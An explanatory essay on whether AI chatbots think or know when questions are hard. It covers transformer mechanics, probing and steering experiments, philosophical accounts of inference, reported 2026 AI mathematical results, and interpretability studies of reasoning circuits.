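# Whether AI chatbots think, and whether they know when a question is hard

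## How a chatbot produces an answer, and why its "thinking" is disputed

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a computer program that answers written questions in ordinary language. Its main component is a large language model, a network of numerical weights that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. People who use chatbots, and many who build them, say the program "thinks" about a question and "knows", or fails to know, when a question is hard. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether either word literally applies. Their disagreement is partly about the machines and partly about what the words mean, so this section first describes how a chatbot works without using either word.

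### From question to answer

A user might ask a chatbot, "Is 91 a prime number?" (It isn't, because 7 times 13 is 91, though it looks prime to many people.) The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here they might be "Is", "91", "a", "prime", "number" and the question mark. For each token, the network looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers don't yet depend on context, so "prime" has the same embedding here as it would in a sentence about prime beef.

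The lists then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with a mixture of information from other tokens, drawing most from those that matter in context (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). In their example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the list for "it" has to take in information from "class". In the question about 91, the list for "prime" takes in information from "91", and the meaning related to beef is ruled out. Layers also contain artificial neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. All the numbers computed in this process are the network's activations, also called its internal or hidden states. They differ with every text, while the network's weights stay fixed from one question to the next.

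One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), which is the probability that the token comes next given all the tokens so far. After the question about 91, "No" might get 0.7 and "Yes" 0.2 (the figures are invented), with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities. Because of the random draw, the same model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

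The weights that make "No" outscore "Yes" come from training, not from a rule someone wrote. A chatbot's training has two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm works through text and code, often trillions of words, and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but is not much use for conversation. Given the question about 91, it may well produce another quiz question, because that is what follows a quiz question on a worksheet. In post-training, developers make the model more useful for conversation by training it further on curated pairs of requests and responses, and then on people's rankings of rival responses, so that the kind of output people prefer becomes more probable.

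Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on simple problems in logic and mathematics if the prompt contained worked examples or merely asked the model to "think step by step", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of a line of models trained to produce such text without being asked. For 91, the chain of thought might try 2, 3 and 5, then arrive at "7 × 13 = 91". The loop does not change. The chain of thought is made of ordinary tokens that go back into the input, so the input to the forward pass that yields "No" now includes the factorisation. Developers typically get this behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training raises the probability of whatever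 earned a reward. Mathematics and programming suit the method because software can check the result. Whether the chain of thought states what actually produced the answer is disputed.

### Probes and steering

People can't interpret a list of several hundred activations just by reading it. To find out what information the activations contain, researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict some property from the activations. They also use steering, which means changing the activations during a forward pass and observing what happens to the output.

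*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) applied both to a small point of grammar, whether a verb agrees with its subject. Hao and Linzen used BERT, an older and much smaller language model that fills in blanked-out words instead of holding conversations. They gave it sentences like "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy" and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". The right verb is "is", although the nearest noun, "teachers", is plural.

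At every layer, BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. Hao and Linzen collected 4,000 of these lists, half from singular subjects and half from plural ones, and trained a probe to tell them apart. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results, and classifies the subject as singular or plural depending on which side of a threshold the total falls.

If the probe gets nearly every case right, the activations differ in some regular way between singular and plural subjects, but BERT may not use that difference when it chooses a verb. The researchers train the probe separately from BERT, and it can settle on any pattern that separates singular from plural, including one that all of BERT's later layers ignore. Yellow fingers similarly predict lung disease without causing it. Millière and Buckner therefore call the evidence from a probe alone "merely correlational".

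So Hao and Linzen changed the activations. The probe's weights pick out a direction in the space of 768 numbers, with singular subjects towards one end and plural subjects towards the other. After finding one such direction they erased it and trained a fresh probe on what was left, and they went on like this until they had eight directions, b₁ to b₈. Any list of activations h has a coordinate along each of them, λ₁ to λ₈. They replaced h with

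h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈).

With α = 1, the coordinates become zero, which removes the information about grammatical number. With α = 2, they change sign, which should change the representation of a singular subject to plural, and higher values push further in the same direction. If the intervention only destroyed information, BERT would get about half the verbs right, as expected by chance. If it changed singular to plural, BERT should get nearly all of them wrong.

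When the change was applied to every word at the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, with α = 5, BERT's error rate rose from 8.3% to 84.6%. As a control, Hao and Linzen made the same change to words that have no singular or plural, and BERT's predictions for those words did not get worse. A change along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 52.8. The eight directions they had found therefore encode whether a word is singular or plural, and very little else.

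Few steering experiments come out this cleanly. Hao and Linzen note that the largest effect in an earlier study on the same kind of sentence was no more than 35 percentage points, which suggests that the model relied only slightly on the encoding and got most of its information elsewhere. The effect also depends on where the activations are changed. When Hao and Linzen altered only the subject's activations at layer eight, accuracy fell just to 57.5%, because by then the information had spread to other words. At the last layer it had moved to the position of the verb, and a change there left 7.6% of verbs correct. A researcher who had steered only at the subject would have badly underestimated the encoding's effect, and Hao and Linzen acknowledge that their method can never prove that a model does *not* use something. Grammatical number is also an easy target because it has two values and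 an immediate effect on the next verb. The difficulty of a question comes in degrees and tends to correlate with length, rare words and subject matter, any of which a probe could pick up instead.

### What the systems did in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. Nine mathematicians then checked the argument and rewrote it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which proves that some arrangements, of ever larger size, have at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for a fixed ε above zero. Their explicit value of ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value refutes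 the conjecture, which perhaps most experts had believed. The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people polished the exposition afterwards with Codex, another OpenAI model. Many of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. One new ingredient was to replace the single number system behind Erdős's grid with an endless sequence of larger and larger ones.

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing open problems that people have solved with AI since September. The greatest of them is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each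 step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent checking programs accept it. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own check of all 175,187 files also produced no errors.

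Some of the other claims are less settled. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution. In November, five outside physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes their admission that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem remains open. The Riemann proof is joint work, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of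 it came from Claude.

Quanta Magazine interviewed people on both sides of the dispute, and none of them denied that reasoning models can produce significant and accurate results. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who has spent years criticizing loose talk about machine reasoning, told the magazine that these are "wondrous times".

The successes don't show how the proofs were found. A Lean check certifies only the finished proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann result, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but do not yet know what it is. There is a smaller gap of the same kind in the unit distance proof, where the model built its sequence of number systems in a way that Alon and colleagues found slightly clumsier than an obvious alternative. They call the reason unclear, and the closest thing to an explanation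 is one line in the chain of thought about possible "nuisances".

### Wishful mnemonics

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons "like a human would". Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Neither man disputes the theorem. Bubeck thinks discussing what the models can do is more productive than arguing over why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that a system should get the right answer for the right reason, because otherwise people can't trust it on questions where nobody can check the answer. Mitchell seems right, since Lean can certify a proof no matter what produced it, but no equivalent tool exists for medical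 advice.

The dispute over vocabulary predates these systems. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized his field for using "wishful mnemonics", labels that name the ability a programmer hopes a part of a program will have. In a passage reprinted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher has assumed what needed to be shown, and is likely to be the first person misled. McDermott suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether one could still convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding.

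Mitchell argues that such words mislead the public and also lead experts to see their systems as more like people than they are, though the words are usually defended as shorthand that experts know not to take literally. A Quanta Magazine writer makes the same criticism of "reasoning", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens", but keeps using the terms without meaning them literally.

McDermott's test is easy to misuse, because giving a loop a dull name does not show that it understands nothing. McDermott himself held the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent". Millière and Buckner use the name "redescription fallacy" for the opposite error, which is to argue that because pretraining rewards token prediction, a language model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason. The inference fails because post-training optimises the model for other ends, and because the objective that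 shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection favoured whatever left offspring, for example, but people do much besides reproduce. Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" can substitute a label for an argument, as naming a loop "UNDERSTAND" did.

One of Mitchell's examples is a remark by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Silver said that one could always ask AlphaGo how well it thought it was doing, and that only towards the end of a certain game had it "thought it would win". The program computed an estimate of its chance of winning, and the estimate rose late in the game. Silver's phrasing implies that the program thinks and that it knows how it stands, which here means that something inside it tracks its own prospects.

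Either claim could be true without the other. A pocket calculator reliably multiplies 7 by 13 but contains nothing that registers whether a sum is hard. A spam filter assigns a probability to each verdict, and those probabilities may be very accurate, yet hardly anyone would say that it thinks about the mail. The two claims also require different evidence. Testing whether a chatbot thinks about 91 requires a standard for thinking and a close examination of what happens between the question and the "No". "Knowing" that the question is hard has several meanings, but testing for any of them requires a record of how often the model gets such questions wrong, and something in its activations or output that rises and falls with that error rate.

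## What would count as thinking or reasoning

Thinking includes daydreaming, remembering, and associating one idea with another. When people say that a chatbot reasons, though, they usually mean that it infers, or draws a conclusion from claims that support it. In *What is inference?*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2012) builds his account around a deliberately simple case. Someone wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, thinks that if it rained last night the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Logicians call this form of argument, "P; if P, then Q; therefore Q", modus ponens.

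Suppose a user types the two premises into a chatbot and asks what follows, and the chatbot writes "The streets are wet." The answer is correct, but a program with no logic in it could have produced the same words, because "rain" and "wet" often appear together. Whether the chatbot inferred anything depends on how it got from the premises to the answer, and philosophers disagree about which processes count as inference.

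### Four standards for inference

Boghossian proposes the Taking Condition: a person infers a conclusion only if he takes his premises to support it and draws it for that reason. He supports this with the example of a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly and directly causes the thought that the world contains so much suffering. The man doesn't infer the second thought from the first, because he doesn't regard his own fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. On this view, inference is something a whole person does to work out what follows from his beliefs, so a process inside him that merely delivers the result doesn't count as inference.

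The condition explains why some inferences seem impossible. The basic axioms of arithmetic entail Fermat's Last Theorem, but no ordinary person could infer the theorem from them in one step, because without the long proof nobody can see that the axioms support it.

To infer that the streets are wet, then, a chatbot would have to believe both premises and draw the conclusion because it took them to support it. A model could write "therefore" without doing this, since it can learn from its training text where the word usually goes. If language models have no beliefs, as many sceptics hold, they can't make inferences in this sense, whether or not they can take premises to support a conclusion.

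But it is hard to say what taking is. If it is a belief about how one's beliefs justify one another, small children can't reason, and they plainly do. Boghossian gives the example of Luke, who is playing hide-and-seek, sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree, and works out that Drew must be behind the hedge instead. If taking is an extra premise that the other premises imply the conclusion, the reasoner needs yet another premise to get from the enlarged set to the conclusion, and so on forever. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. Boghossian knows both problems but keeps the condition, while granting in later work that quick inferences like the one about rain seem to involve no explicit state of taking. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge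 people ordinarily gain by inference. If the critics are right, a chatbot could fail Boghossian's test and still reason.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a less intellectual standard, the bare inferential transition. This is a step from one discursive mental state to another, where "discursive" means that a state has parts arranged like words in a sentence. A rule built into the system must take it from the first state to the second because of how those parts are arranged, with nothing else intervening. In the rain case, the system needs an internal state with a slot for P, a slot for Q and something that functions as "if". The rule responds only to this arrangement, so it would treat thoughts about black chairs and brown couches the same way. The system need not be conscious of the step or reflect on it. If it is also disposed to endorse the step, the transition counts as "rich".

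The rule need not be a good one. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) gives the example of affirming the consequent, which would lead from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" to "it rained", even though a street-cleaning lorry could have wet them. A mind with that rule built in would still be inferring, though badly. A system can also have a sound rule and often break it, because "built in" describes what the system would do if nothing interfered. A handful of right or wrong answers therefore can't show whether a language model has the rule. A chatbot's ability to write in sentences doesn't settle the matter either, because the network's layers pass lists of numbers to each other. Experiments on the network's internal computation are needed to find out whether those lists have sentence-like parts.

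Nicholas Shea, as Millière and Buckner present his view, distinguishes two kinds of computation without requiring a sentence-like format. A content-specific computation depends on what its inputs are about, as when a model has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A non-content-specific computation follows the same procedure whatever the subject, and modus ponens is the standard example. Changing the conclusion in the rain example helps tell them apart. A learned link between rain and wetness doesn't help a model that is given "If it rained last night, the lamp is green" and "It rained last night", and it favours the wrong answer if the first premise is "If it rained last night, the streets are dry". A model that got hundreds of such variations right would be behaving as if it followed a general procedure, although finding that procedure in its activations would be better evidence.

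People also make mistakes on such tests. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which language models show the same bias. If reasoning required ignoring content completely, most people would not qualify. Shea thinks human concepts support both kinds of computation.

Cameron Buckner looked for the minimum requirements for inference, so that animals and infants could meet them. His example is a group of lions that, unlike most lions, hunt giraffes. They have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. A lioness who sees a giraffe in deep sand judges the situation to be similar to earlier successful hunts, and attacks. She uses no sentences or logical rules, but her attack isn't a fixed reflex, because she would keep her distance from the same giraffe on firm ground.

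A chatbot could treat the rain argument in this way, without a rule for "if", by classifying the prompt as similar to earlier cases in which someone stated a condition and then said that it held. Millière and Buckner write that a language model passes only if its procedures are sensitive to structure and carry over to new cases, so merely activating a memorised pair of input and output is not enough. A model that could only get from "rain" to "wet" would fail, but one that could handle the green lamp example would probably pass.

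Millière and Buckner consider the case that language models reason weak if reasoning requires a person's attitudes and endorsement, but increasingly good if it requires only orderly transitions between structured representations. That seems fair, but it means "Does it reason?" has no single answer. The same chatbot could meet Buckner's standard for reasoning and fail Boghossian's, even if everyone agreed on how it works.

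### The Chinese Room and the lookup table

Some philosophers have tried to settle whether machines think by looking only at their behavior. Descartes held that using words aptly in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. In 1950 Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed asking instead whether a computer could pass for a person in written conversation. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) defends Turing by arguing that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent. That may be true of a chatbot's effects on society, but it doesn't tell us whether those people are right.

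John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that conversation is not enough to show understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rulebook to match the shapes and copy out answers that a native speaker might have written. He has no idea what any of it means. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment* applies the story to ChatGPT, comparing the training text to a filing cabinet and the probabilities to the instructions the man follows.

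The best reply to Searle is that understanding would belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and paper, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. This assumes that the man would be aware of any understanding that went on in his head, and someone who thinks the whole system understands has no reason to accept that.

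Handling symbols correctly still doesn't guarantee that they mean anything to the system. But this point about meaning has less force against the claim that a system can make inferences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's rules depend only on structure, so the man in Searle's Chinese room could carry out modus ponens on Chinese sentences without knowing whether they were about rain or lamps. Searle would deny that the slips of paper are mental states. The remaining question is how a model's internal states could be about rain.

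According to some theories, a name refers to someone through its history. A person who knows almost nothing about Kurt Gödel can still refer to him, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a language model's words could refer in the same way, since its training text comes from people whose words have such histories. However, the original theory also required each speaker to intend to use the name as others had, and nobody has established that a language model can intend anything. Some philosophers now argue that the intention is unnecessary.

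In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine, nicknamed Blockhead, that stores every possible conversation of a given length, with a sensible reply at each point. It looks up whatever the user has typed and prints the stored reply. The machine would pass Turing's test, yet it does nothing that anyone would call thinking, so good conversation can't prove that thinking took place. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about meaning.

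Block's argument seems logically unanswerable, but language models are not Blockheads. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible inputs of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but no physical device could store replies to even a minute fraction of the rest. Millière and Buckner add that language models do memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text not found in their training data. A sceptic can still make the weaker claim that models interpolate, meaning that they do well on questions that resemble their training examples and fail on others. Block's argument doesn't support that claim, which depends on how models handle unfamiliar questions and on what happens inside them.

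### "It only predicts the next word"

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine patterns from their training text without understanding what the text is about. A popular version of this argument is that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else and so can't reason. That version commits the redescription fallacy described earlier.

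The parrot argument has a gap, because saying that a model predicts the next token leaves open how it does so. To predict what follows "7 × 13 =", a model has to produce the product. It may have memorised this one, but to lower its error on multiplications that weren't in its training data, it needs some method of multiplying. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers similarly distinguishes how people train a system from the processes it runs once trained. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the parrot argument would also imply that image-recognition programs don't represent features of the world, since they learn patterns too, yet researchers often take them to do so.

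Sceptics often argue that chatbots don't understand questions because they are just text predictors. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the system understands them, and if it leaves understanding out, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

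The dilemma misses an option. A sceptic can say that text prediction explains all the outputs that make people believe chatbots understand, without conceding that they do or assuming that they don't. But the sceptic then has to explain those outputs case by case, for a trained network with billions of weights, and repeating that the network predicts text doesn't do that. The training objective is still useful evidence about which abilities a model was likely to acquire.

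### Can a language model be rational?

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational, meaning that they mostly respond correctly to their evidence. They also argue that if ChatGPT thought, it would not be rational, and they conclude that it doesn't think. The argument is valid, because its premises imply that if ChatGPT thought, it would be both rational and not rational.

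The premise about ChatGPT rests on a claim about its evidence. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang hold that any beliefs ChatGPT started from would be about statistical patterns among tokens. If it moved from those to a belief about Paris, it would be confusing words with things. If its conclusions were also about tokens, it might respond correctly to its evidence, but it would at best be thinking about tokens, not the world.

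Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the other premise. They argue that an irrational thinker makes incorrect inferences, that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that anyone who infers thinks. A teacher who marks a faulty proof concludes that the student made a bad inference, not that the student made none. Buckner's lioness may misjudge the depth of the sand, but she has still drawn a conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang had in mind a more extreme case, in which a supposed thinker's beliefs never fit its evidence, and they would rather say that such a thing doesn't think at all. The student example doesn't answer them, because the student presumably gets other proofs right. If nothing a system did ever fit its evidence, it would be hard to say what made its transitions inferences.

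The premise about evidence looks weaker. Historians know of the Battle of Hastings only from texts and objects, yet their beliefs are about the battle. Facts about words can also be evidence about the world. If nearly every document that mentions the capital of France names Paris, that is a strong reason to believe that Paris is the capital. Post-training may also change what a model's internal states are about. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mollo and Millière that when people reward factually accurate answers, training selects internal states for tracking facts, and so gives those states the function of representing the world. The objection is strongest for a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and nobody has shown that such functions arise in every chatbot. Stoljar and Zhang are right that their opponents must explain what makes an internal state about Paris,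 but they don't show that no explanation is possible.

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models, if they think at all, only associate and don't reason. Their test for whether a transition is associative is what can change it. Someone who got sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel nauseated by its smell even after learning that poison added to the fish caused the illness. Reasons don't change an association, but it can change through extinction, in which the two things repeatedly occur apart, or counterconditioning, in which one of them acquires an opposite value. The researchers think that continued pretraining works by extinction, because a model that always follows "sleep" with "furiously" stops doing so after enough text in which the words don't go together, and that post-training on human ratings works by counterconditioning, because low scores discourage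 a response.

In conversation, a chatbot that has blamed the fish will probably change its answer when the user mentions the poison, which the nauseated diner can't do. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that chatting is especially tricky to classify, but they deny that it amounts to changing a transition by reasons. A fair test would have to compare how the chatbot responds to good and bad reasons, since a chatbot that gives in to every objection isn't responding to reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues' conclusion also depends on a sharp distinction between association and inference, which Buckner rejects, treating inference as a refined form of association.

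### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever argue in the opposite direction. They begin with what they take to be a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when asked for the capital of France. They then link this understanding to other mental abilities. Whatever understands an English question knows what the words mean. Whatever reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows things about it, and whatever knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. A system that selects actions to reach its goals can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They consider each link reasonable in the absence of strong evidence against it, but don't claim that the links hold by definition.

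Cappelen and Dever also argue that chatbots' mistakes don't show that chatbots lack minds. Children invent facts, ignore questions and walk off in the middle of a conversation, and nobody doubts that children have minds. Cappelen and Dever use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for inferring from poor performance that there is no ability at all.

The argument depends mostly on what "answers" means. A pocket calculator that gives 91 for 7 × 13 has answered a question in a thin sense, but nobody credits it with an intention. Cappelen and Dever's links are plausible in the richer sense, where answering is something done on purpose, but it is much less clear that one can simply observe ChatGPT doing that. They reply that people recognise answering in one another every day without a theory of mind or a brain scan. But people have further evidence about one another, because they are alike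 in body, upbringing and much else.

Users also attributed empathy and understanding to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Cappelen and Dever say that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but persists with current models. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a more persistent impression may be a stronger illusion. Gottlieb and colleagues raise a different problem for arguments from ability. Seeing requires the visual system to infer the layout of a scene from ambiguous light, but the person who sees doesn't make that inference. A chatbot might likewise depend on inference to answer a question without being a reasoner itself.

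Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) take a middle position in *Deflating Deflationism*. They define inflationism as the view that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are accurate or appropriate, and deflationism as the denial of that view. They start from the example of someone who has corresponded with a pen-pal for years and found them coherent and interested. That person would assume the pen-pal had a mind, and the paper argues that it would be arbitrary to drop the assumption merely on learning that the pen-pal was a machine. The assumption is only a default, and further evidence can overturn it.

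Deflationists challenge claims that chatbots have minds in two main ways. The first, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the robustness strategy, compares a model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, and so has probably memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this method but warn that failures can have other causes. Language models were notoriously bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. That makes the mistake more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, though the Ark was Noah's. The second, the etiological strategy, explains a model's behaviour by how it arose, for instance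 through training on human text, without appealing to mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues think that both strategies weaken the stronger claims about chatbot minds but that neither refutes all of them.

They settle on a modest inflationism. Everyday talk gives some justification, open to correction, for attributing states that make few metaphysical demands, such as beliefs, desires and knowledge. Attributing phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, calls for much more caution. This position seems more defensible than Cappelen and Dever's conclusion, because each attribution needs its own evidence. But it is of little help with reasoning in particular. Someone could agree that a chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France and still not know whether it reached its conclusion about the wet streets by a rule, by resemblance to earlier cases or by habit.

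### Thinking and consciousness

Whether a chatbot thinks is a separate question from whether it is conscious, because thinking concerns what a system does with information and consciousness concerns whether it feels like anything to be that system. People sometimes solve a problem while attending to something else, which suggests that thinking can be unconscious, and an animal in pain may feel a great deal while inferring nothing. Research on how people perceive minds, summarised by Freire and colleagues, also separates agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pleasure and pain. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious, and Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book, partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing. Of the four standards, only Boghossian's links the two questions, since it covers only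 conscious, voluntary reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's bare transitions, Shea's computations and Buckner's categorisations could all occur in a system that feels nothing.

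## What the network computes before it writes

A chatbot that says the streets are wet may have inferred it from the rain, or it may merely have linked rain with wetness. To find out which, researchers reword a familiar problem and check whether the answer changes as it should, or they change activations inside the network and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

### Altered puzzles and content effects

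"What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" is a well-known trick question, since they weigh the same. If someone asks instead about one kilogram of metal and two kilograms of feathers, a careful reader will pick the feathers, but a model that has only learned what people say about metal and feathers will still answer that they weigh the same. Millière and Buckner cite half a dozen studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models' performance collapsed after trivial changes to a problem that were easy for people. Sceptics conclude that the models had memorised common problems and their answers.

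These results are old for this field. The paper on variations of the kilogram question dates from 2023, before the first reasoning models. Millière and Buckner wrote in 2026 that models which solve advanced mathematics problems "can still fail" on such variations, but they cite the 2023 paper, which did not test models from 2026. The studies do show that success on a famous puzzle was poor evidence of reasoning in the models of their time.

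A related weakness has lasted longer. How well language models reason, like how well people do, depends partly on what a problem is about, even when the logic is the same. Psychologists call this a content effect. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". They have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule, and most choose wrongly. They do much better on the same logical problem when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is about underage drinking. People's preference for believable conclusions is another content effect. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), whose work Millière and Buckner describe, found content effects in language models on this task, on syllogisms, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.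 The models also tended to be less confident on the problems that took people longer.

More recent models still do this with syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 of the best models then available with four styles of prompt, and most did better when logic and intuition agreed.

People show content effects too, so these errors don't settle whether a model reasons. A model could have a general procedure that its knowledge of the world sometimes interferes with, or it could have thousands of separate habits, including biases, picked up from people's writing. Both would produce the same pattern of errors, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one it has.

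### Following a chain of assignments

The clearest internal evidence comes from a small network that was not trained on English. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 450,000 short programs. Each program assigns values to letters and ends with a query for the value of one letter. For example, a program might contain the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", followed by a query for z. To answer 8, the network has to trace z to q to b and ignore assignments that don't affect z. These chains had up to four steps.

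At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Then its accuracy jumped to 56%, because it had found the shortcut of giving the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This worked fairly well because the researchers' program generator tended to put the starting value of a long chain near the top. Much later in training, accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9% on programs the network had not seen, whatever the length of the chain.

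To see how the network did it, Wu and colleagues ran it on two versions of a program that differed only in the starting number, such as 8 and 3. They copied the activations for one token at one layer from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, those activations were carrying the number. Repeating this across tokens and layers let them follow the number from the "8" in the first line to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the question. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another, moved the number, mostly between the sixth and ninth layers. One head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network represents different steps in a similar form.

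The letters and numbers also occupied separate parts of the activations. Swapping only the part that encodes the number changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the part that encodes the letter did so in 87%. But the trace is incomplete, since in four-step chains the signal disappeared after the second assignment.

The network also kept its old shortcut for the first line. When the answer was there, the earliest layers usually moved the number straight to the end of the program, and the network used the step-by-step method only where the shortcut would fail. The network was right almost every time, but its accuracy alone would not have shown that it used two methods.

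### A circuit for syllogisms

Wu's network had been trained only on these programs. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for something similar in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model trained on ordinary text. They gave it "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with random letters in place of A, B and C, and compared the probability of the correct answer, C, with that of B.

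Early on, the network leans towards B, because the text already contains "All A are B" and repeating it is the simplest continuation. Some attention heads then detect that B occurs in both premises, and a head in layer 11 lowers B's score in response. Later heads copy C to the end of the text, and C ends up with the highest score. Kim and colleagues call this an error-correction mechanism and point out that it differs from how a human expert would apply a rule of logic.

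They then tested whether this group of heads, or circuit, accounts for the model's performance. Replacing a head's output with its average over many inputs removes what the head contributes to the particular case. Doing this to the heads in the circuit reduced performance. When the researchers did this to all the other heads instead, the circuit alone restored the model's original performance.

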